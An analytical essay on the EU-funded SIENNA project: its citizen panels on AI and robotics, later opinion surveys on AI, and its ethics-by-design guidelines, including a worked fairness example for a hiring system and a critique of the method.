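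SIENNA's *Qualitative research exploring public attitudes to AI and robotics* (2019), or D4.6, acknowledges the limits of the panels. The original idea was deliberative research, which gives people time to learn about a subject and think it over, but there was no money to bring participants back for a second meeting. The consortium also preferred to cover many examples rather than a few in depth. Each panel spent about 35 minutes on AI, 35 on robots and 35 on a local topic: drones in Paris, self-driving cars in Warsaw and Madrid, and robots and jobs in Hamburg and Athens.

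To save money, Kantar did not transcribe the recordings. Moderators summarised the note-takers' notes for their own country, and a team in Britain looked for themes in the five summaries. They found five conditions that made a technology more acceptable:

- Control: people wanted a human to supervise the machine, make the final decision and be able to take over, for example at the wheel of a self-driving car.
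- Familiarity: people were more comfortable with things they already used. French and German participants mostly accepted dating applications because they were already common, while Spanish participants had more doubts.
- Understanding: it helped if people knew what a machine was for and roughly how it worked. Factory robots and robot vacuum cleaners did better here than AI, which people found harder to grasp.
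- Perceived value: people valued practical help, such as defusing bombs or changing hospital sheets, and disliked machines that offered empathy or intimacy. Humanoid robots did worst. Participants saw no need for the human shape and feared it would confuse children, a worry close to one in SIENNA's ethical analysis.
- Safety: people accepted robots for household chores more easily than robots for surgery, where a failure could injure someone.

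These are hypotheses about why people accept some uses and reject others. Kantar did not vary one condition while holding the rest constant, and familiarity and understanding are hard to tell apart. The examples were mostly consumer products, chosen because people would recognise them, which may also have made familiarity look more important than it is. SIENNA's panel report acknowledges that people might have been less positive about policing, surveillance or the use of personal data by social media companies.

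Participants at first liked the idea of an AI judge giving verdicts without emotional bias, but changed their minds as they talked. A Greek participant said that if a woman had killed her husband, a human judge would consider that she had three children and that he had been abusing her. A Polish participant thought a machine would not recognise remorse, and another expected automation to produce more decisions faster, but not better ones. An AI judge fails the condition of control, and its value is doubtful.

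Citizens objected that AI lacks emotional intelligence, but they did not want anyone to program it into AI systems, so better AI might not have satisfied them. They would accept AI that sorts information for a human judge. The judge would formally remain in charge, but a judge with too many cases might simply defer to the AI.

The five conditions explain less about participants' reactions to the voting adviser, a system that would learn about a person's life and recommend how to vote. Voters could ignore the advice and would still have the final say, but participants in all five countries disliked the system, especially in Spain and Germany. They feared that hackers or its makers would manipulate it, that it would keep records of people's politics, and that it would only reinforce choices people had already made. They preferred a database with information on every party. Participants' idea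 of control seems to include control over how they form their opinions, as well as the right to overrule a machine.

The script may have contributed to this reaction. The handout described a system that gives recommendations, but moderators introduced it as one of several that could make decisions for people, including whom to vote for.

At the end of the panel day, 167 of the 245 participants who answered thought AI would have a positive impact on society, and 35 thought it would have a negative one. Kantar had not asked this in the morning, so there is no earlier figure to show whether discussion made people more positive. Between the morning and the end of the day, the number who ticked "hopeful" about AI rose from 49 to 80, and the number who ticked "anxious" rose from 23 to 38. SIENNA treats these questionnaires as a workshop activity and warns against reading them as a survey.

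### What participants wanted done

The session set aside only fifteen minutes for remedies, and some groups did not get through every topic. Participants wanted rules to guarantee that a human makes the final decision, and a way to appeal when that decision rests on advice from AI. They also wanted strict standards, especially in health care and transport. Some suggestions were for commissions, perhaps of experts, legislators and ordinary citizens, to examine systems still in development. Participants said governments and companies should be more open about risks and about which technologies they fund.

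Some people in every country doubted that regulation could keep up with the technology. The worry about Europe's competitiveness came from the German panel.

Participants suggested retraining people who lose their jobs to machines and compensating them until they find new work. They also suggested quotas on the share of robot workers and a tax on companies that use robots. One French participant thought that a company whose robot replaced six workers should pay compensation for six. But the moderators' script had already mentioned taxes, quotas and retraining, so it is unclear how many of these ideas participants would have thought of on their own.

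### Later surveys

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries in 2025, including all eleven of SIENNA's. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median shares were 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. The 16% is much lower than SIENNA's 46% in 2019, but the gap is not good evidence that public support has collapsed, because the surveys offered different answers. People with mixed feelings could choose Pew's middle answer, while SIENNA's respondents had to pick a number, and only a 5 counted as neutral.

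American polls from 2026 show how much the answer options matter. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five of them. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while only 9% were mainly excited and 52% were mainly concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in both polls.

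Survey answers also depend on what the question is about. In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published surveys within a week of each other, each covering 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports pessimism about jobs and inequality. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of Gallup's countries. Both findings can be true, just as SIENNA's respondents could expect more inequality and still be positive overall.

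Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) surveyed feelings about "products and services using AI" in 32 countries. Nearly equal shares of people were excited and nervous, and people were often both. In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries whether their attitude to AI was positive, negative or neither. Spaniards were more positive than negative (37% to 21%), while Americans were more negative than positive. In all nine countries, people thought AI's effect on national democracy had been negative on balance, which fits the panels' dislike of the voting adviser.

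Brazil shows why it is risky to infer a trend from such comparisons. In 2019, 53% of Brazilians gave a positive score in SIENNA's survey, one of the highest figures. In 2025, about half told Pew Research Center that they were mainly concerned. Brazilian opinion may well have soured, but Kantar surveyed people by telephone for SIENNA and asked about robots as well as AI, while Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face and asked a different question with different answer options. Opinion in South Korea looks more stable. Only 16% there were mainly concerned in 2025, the lowest share in Pew's survey.

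SIENNA ran its survey only once, so it can't show a trend in opinion. Pew has asked Americans nearly the same question since 2021, when people who were mainly concerned outnumbered those who were mainly excited by about two to one. Roser notes that by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Ipsos, which has tracked opinion in many countries since 2022, found a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and little change since.

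## The ethical guidelines SIENNA proposed to the European Commission

Before writing its guidelines, SIENNA reviewed the existing guidance for AI researchers. The European Network of Research Ethics Committees led this work in 2018. A research ethics committee gives an opinion on whether proposed research is ethically acceptable before the work begins. For D4.3, *Survey of REC approaches and codes for Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*, Tambornino, Lanzerath and colleagues (2018) searched internationally and in thirteen countries (the twelve in the legal study plus Japan) for professional codes of ethics, recommendations from advisory groups, and instructions for dealing with ethics in a research proposal. They also surveyed committee members in eleven countries.

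The survey found little in the many codes and advisory documents that a committee could apply to an AI project. General guidelines on AI were abundant, but few dealt with research practice or the role of committees, according to *An Ethical framework for the development and use of AI and robotics* (Brey, Jansen and colleagues, 2020), which cites the survey. Brey, Jansen and colleagues knew of no internationally accepted code of ethics for AI specialists or robotics engineers. The codes for computer scientists and electrical engineers also covered these professions but did not address their particular problems.

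Tambornino and colleagues also set criteria for SIENNA's own guidelines. The guidelines should have a clear focus and purpose, be practical enough to follow, and come with a plan for keeping them up to date. The terms they use should leave "no room for varying interpretations", a standard the later guidelines do not meet.

### A strategy for everyone involved

In April 2020, Brey and colleagues submitted SIENNA's ethical framework, D4.7. It adopts, with minor changes, the principles of an expert group appointed by the Commission. They proposed no new principles because they thought there were already enough. The main guidelines of 2019, from the expert group, the OECD and the engineering association IEEE, shared nine principles: privacy, autonomy, freedom, dignity, safety and security, fairness, accountability, well-being and transparency. China's guidelines were largely similar.

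A programmer who accepts all nine principles may still not know how to apply them, or may have a manager who allows no time for it. D4.7 therefore identifies who influences AI and what each could do. Developers would assess the effects of a system and build ethics into its design. Organisations that deploy AI would adopt rules for operating it and give their users guidelines. Company boards would appoint a member as an "ethics leader". Universities would require AI students to take an ethics course, and the media would explain the technology to the public.

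The framework gives regulators much less direction. Its policy section mostly lists open questions, such as whether to put ethical guidelines into law. SIENNA's lawyers answered some of them three months later. The framework has no methods for civil society organisations or the general public. Brey and colleagues also admit that it is often unclear who should develop a particular method. They hope someone will volunteer, as the IEEE did with its standards, and expect governments to act if nobody does.

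### Six proposals

SIENNA had planned to follow this with a code of conduct for researchers. But the people it consulted advised against another high-level document, and the project changed the task. In D5.4, from February 2021, Resseguier, Brey and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stakeholder Strategy and Practical Tools for Ethical AI and Robotics*, offer six separate documents:

- an updated version of the strategy, which adds long-term studies of AI's effects on society
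- *Ethics by Design and Ethics of Use*, a set of tasks for people who build, buy or run AI systems
- a plan to win over industry by certifying products, installations and staff
- 27 research ethics guidelines in six categories, with extra ones for particular techniques and uses
- proposals for education and training, with a Harvard module as the model for teaching ethics within computer science
- *Ethics as Attention to Context*, which criticises AI ethics for relying too much on abstract principles that are poorly suited to deep social and political problems.

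The documents are not fully consistent. The strategy states that no product can be called "ethical" in itself and that SIENNA is offering a method rather than a label. Yet the plan for industry recommends such a label, modelled on the EU's energy ratings, so that buyers can judge a system's ethical status instantly. The plan also relies on companies seeking certificates voluntarily because customers want them, but it would keep uncertified systems off the market.

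SIENNA consulted staff from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, UNESCO and the Commission on these drafts at a workshop in September 2020. A two-week public consultation in January 2021 attracted much less interest. The acknowledgements list three individuals and the French Transhumanist Association.

It is unclear what difference the survey and citizen panels made. Resseguier and colleagues say they took public views into account, and they cite both studies, but neither the strategy nor the design guidelines trace any recommendation to something the public said. Some of the content matches what the panels wanted, such as human oversight and a way to complain. This is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission's expert group had already asked for human oversight.

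The guidelines require less than the public wanted in two places. Panel participants wanted a human to make the final decision, but the design guidelines let developers leave out human oversight if they can give compelling reasons. Most survey respondents rejected human-like robots, but the guidelines only require that nobody mistake a system for a person, so they would allow a robot with a human face if it came with a clear notice that it is a robot.

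### What ethics by design means

Ethics by design means building ethical requirements into each stage of a system's development. Resseguier and colleagues contrast it with the usual case, in which people discover an ethical problem after the system is finished, often because it has begun to harm someone. It also differs from review by a research ethics committee, which typically examines the plan once and leaves the rest to the researchers.

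Ethics of use applies to the organisation that runs the system. The organisation remains responsible for the ethics of a system it bought. A well-designed system can become unfair if its new owner feeds it different data or uses it for another purpose. SIENNA therefore wrote separate guidelines for planning a project, acquiring a system, putting it into operation and monitoring it afterwards.

Unlike machine ethics, ethics by design leaves moral reasoning to people. A program that sorts loan applications can meet every requirement without any representation of fairness. Resseguier and colleagues blur this distinction when they cite Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of ethical requirements, because Asimov's robots were supposed to understand and obey the laws.

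### From values to tasks

The method starts from six values: human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. Each value leads to requirements that the system or the people building it must meet. Transparency, for example, requires that users know they are dealing with a machine. Each requirement leads to tasks. For this one, designers must look for features that could mislead people, developers must build a notice, and testers must check that users understand it.

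The tasks belong to six phases that every AI project goes through in some form. The team decides what the system is for, specifies its requirements, designs its overall structure, collects and prepares data, builds the system and tests it. To use the method, a team identifies these phases in its own process, lists the requirements that matter in each, and adds any others needed for the system's particular use.

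How this works depends on the development process. Agile teams build software in short, repeated cycles, so they would repeat many of the tasks in each cycle. The V-model pairs each design stage with a later testing stage, so a requirement written early should have a matching test. CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects, already has stages for understanding and preparing data, where checks for bias fit naturally.

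The first version of D4.7 had detailed instructions for all three. Brey and colleagues removed them in December 2020, when they moved ethics by design to D5.4, but the introduction to the revised D4.7 still lists the missing chapter. D5.4 has only the general model and leaves the matching to each team.

### Fairness in a hiring system

SIENNA's guidelines can be applied fairly easily to software that ranks job applicants, although they do not work through this example. One requirement that follows from the value of fairness is that the system should avoid bias in its data and algorithm.

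| Phase | Task | What the team might do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Check the aim against the values and consult the people affected | Replace "find people like our best staff" with a list of skills the job needs |
| Requirements | Assess the risks and choose suitable techniques | Choose a model that can give reasons for each score |
| Overall design | Plan for records, human control and accessibility | Let recruiters overrule a ranking, and make sure blind applicants can use the form |
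| Data | Treat data as biased until tests show otherwise | Find that past records include few women, correct for this and document how |
| Development | Check the algorithm for bias | Change only an applicant's sex and see whether the score changes |
| Testing | Test the system against all its ethical requirements | Compare results for men and women, and treat an unfair gap as a bug |

The last step is harder than it looks because the result can depend on how fairness is defined. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the system shortlists 30 men and 20 women, it fails a standard that gives both groups the same chance of being shortlisted. But if 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and everyone on the shortlist is among them, the system has chosen half of the qualified people in each group. It then passes a standard that gives qualified men and qualified women the same chance. That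 result also depends on who decided what "qualified" means, and their decision may have been biased.

SIENNA's guidelines do not settle which test to use. Resseguier and colleagues say they mean philosophical rather than mathematical fairness, and they give it three possible meanings: treating everyone the same, giving people what they deserve, and following the relevant rules. In this example, the first two can lead to opposite verdicts. The method usefully makes the team look for a gap and record how it responded, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and why.

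The check in the development phase also has a weakness. A system may ignore an applicant's stated sex but still mark down career breaks, which are more common among women. The team would miss this if it changed only the applicant's stated sex.

### The Commission's version

In November 2021 the Commission published guidance for researchers based on this work, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021). Dainow and Brey keep the six phases and the six values, which they call principles. They also credit the Commission's expert group and the SHERPA project, which had published the first version of the method in 2019. Brandt Dainow had worked with Brey on SIENNA's version at the University of Twente.

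The people involved overlapped a good deal. Albena Kuyumdzhieva of the Commission, who coordinated the guidance, had taken part in SIENNA's 2020 workshop. Bernd Stahl, who coordinated SHERPA, reviewed D4.3, D4.7 and the guidance itself. This overlap probably helped the proposals reach the Commission, but it also makes their adoption weak evidence of how well the method works.

The guidance has less authority than its origin suggests. According to a disclaimer, it "does not constitute official EU guidance", and applicants to Horizon Europe, the research programme that followed Horizon 2020, do not have to use the method. Yet the word "MUST" appears in capitals dozens of times. The guidance also seems to have been published in a hurry, since the privacy section still contains what looks like a reviewer's comment, beginning "Can we think of adding requirements on data trusts".

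Ethics review itself is compulsory for AI projects in the programme. The EU's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for grant applicants, requires AI systems to comply with the principles and values of the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights. The review procedure included nine questions about AI, and researchers who answered yes to any had to explain how they would deal with the issue. Ethics by design is one recommended way to do so.

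The guidance contains 63 numbered tasks. Overall design and detailed development have 21 each, testing has eight, data has six and the specification of requirements has five. Only two belong to the first phase, in which the team decides what the system is for. This is odd, because that phase is the best time to abandon a bad idea. Dainow and Brey do say that a project should not proceed if its aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles, and they provide a checklist for this phase.

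SHERPA also promoted the method through training. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* recommends courses for Horizon Europe researchers, on the grounds that many people working on AI lacked ethical awareness and guidance. Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021) prepared course materials and tried them out with researchers and Commission staff. Outside the two projects, AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) uses a definition in line with the guidance. These examples don't show how many teams used the method or whether it improved their systems.

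### The case for ethics by design

The argument for the method goes roughly as follows:

1. Some design choices have moral consequences however people use the product. An app that secretly shares its users' personal data violates their privacy in almost any setting.
2. Many of these choices are difficult to reverse once the system is finished.
3. Developers make the choices, and most of them have little training in ethics.
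4. Developers handle ethical problems better when they have specific tasks within their normal work than when they have only general principles or a review at the end.
5. Organisations should therefore build ethical tasks into development.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. If a system must keep readable records of its decisions, for instance, planning for this is much easier than adding it to dozens of finished components. The third is plausible. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which SIENNA did not test by comparing systems built with and without the method. Resseguier and colleagues tell managers that there is no established best practice, that every company will be doing this for the first time, and that development will almost certainly slow down and cost more.

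Critics can also object that the values are too vague to guide anyone. One requirement is that a system should not, "on balance", reduce the well-being of the people it affects, which leaves almost everything to judgement. The usual reply is that a method for every kind of AI has to be general, and that engineers already work with general requirements such as reliability. But engineers can measure reliability, for example by counting failures, and have no comparable measure of dignity. The reply is more convincing for requirements such as keeping records or telling users that they are talking to a machine.

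Values can also conflict. A company may need to know its applicants' ethnicity to check whether its hiring system disadvantages an ethnic minority, but the principle of data minimisation requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. Dainow and Brey write that nobody should use data minimisation to hide bias, and that developers should deal with bias without harming privacy. They do not explain what to do when that is impossible. This conflict is routine and could arise in almost any hiring system, so it is not enough to answer that the tasks are for routine problems and that an ethicist should help with unusual ones.

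Another worry is that teams will just tick boxes. A team that answers "no" on the checklist has to explain how it will reduce the risk, so "yes" is the easiest answer. The method offers some protection by asking teams to consult outsiders, document their reasons and give someone the authority to enforce ethical decisions, but these steps take time. In a project of four person-years, spending half a percent of the budget on ethics allows about one working week for up to 63 tasks, so the team will probably tick boxes.

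Companies may also use voluntary ethics to avoid regulation. SIENNA's other work is a fair answer to this concern, since its lawyers called for binding law and Dainow and Brey treat ethics as an addition to legal duties. The plan for industry is more open to the criticism because it recommends a "light touch" and suggests that if governments regulate certification at all, they should first let practice develop for 10 to 20 years. The Commission instead proposed the AI Act two months later. One of the plan's arguments is that strict rules would drive AI developers abroad, but this is weak because the EU can apply its rules to any product sold there, wherever the developer is based.

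General-purpose models are the most serious difficulty for the method in 2026. The method's first step is to decide what the system is for, but a company that trains a model to write, program and answer questions cannot know all the ways people will use it. It is also unclear what "representative" data would be for a model that anyone might use for anything. The developer can still do some of the tasks, such as documenting the model's limits and making it less likely to deceive people. Most of the other tasks fall to whoever builds a product on the model or uses it.

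SIENNA partly foresaw this. Its plan for industry includes separate certificates for AI platforms that supply many products, and its guidance advises buyers to ask vendors how they documented their systems and to prefer those who can answer. But Dainow and Brey devote twelve pages to design and only three to use, and for products built on general-purpose models the proportions should be closer to the reverse. A company that builds its hiring tool on someone else's model may never see the training data, but it can still run the tool on test applications, compare the results for different groups, and decide not to use it.
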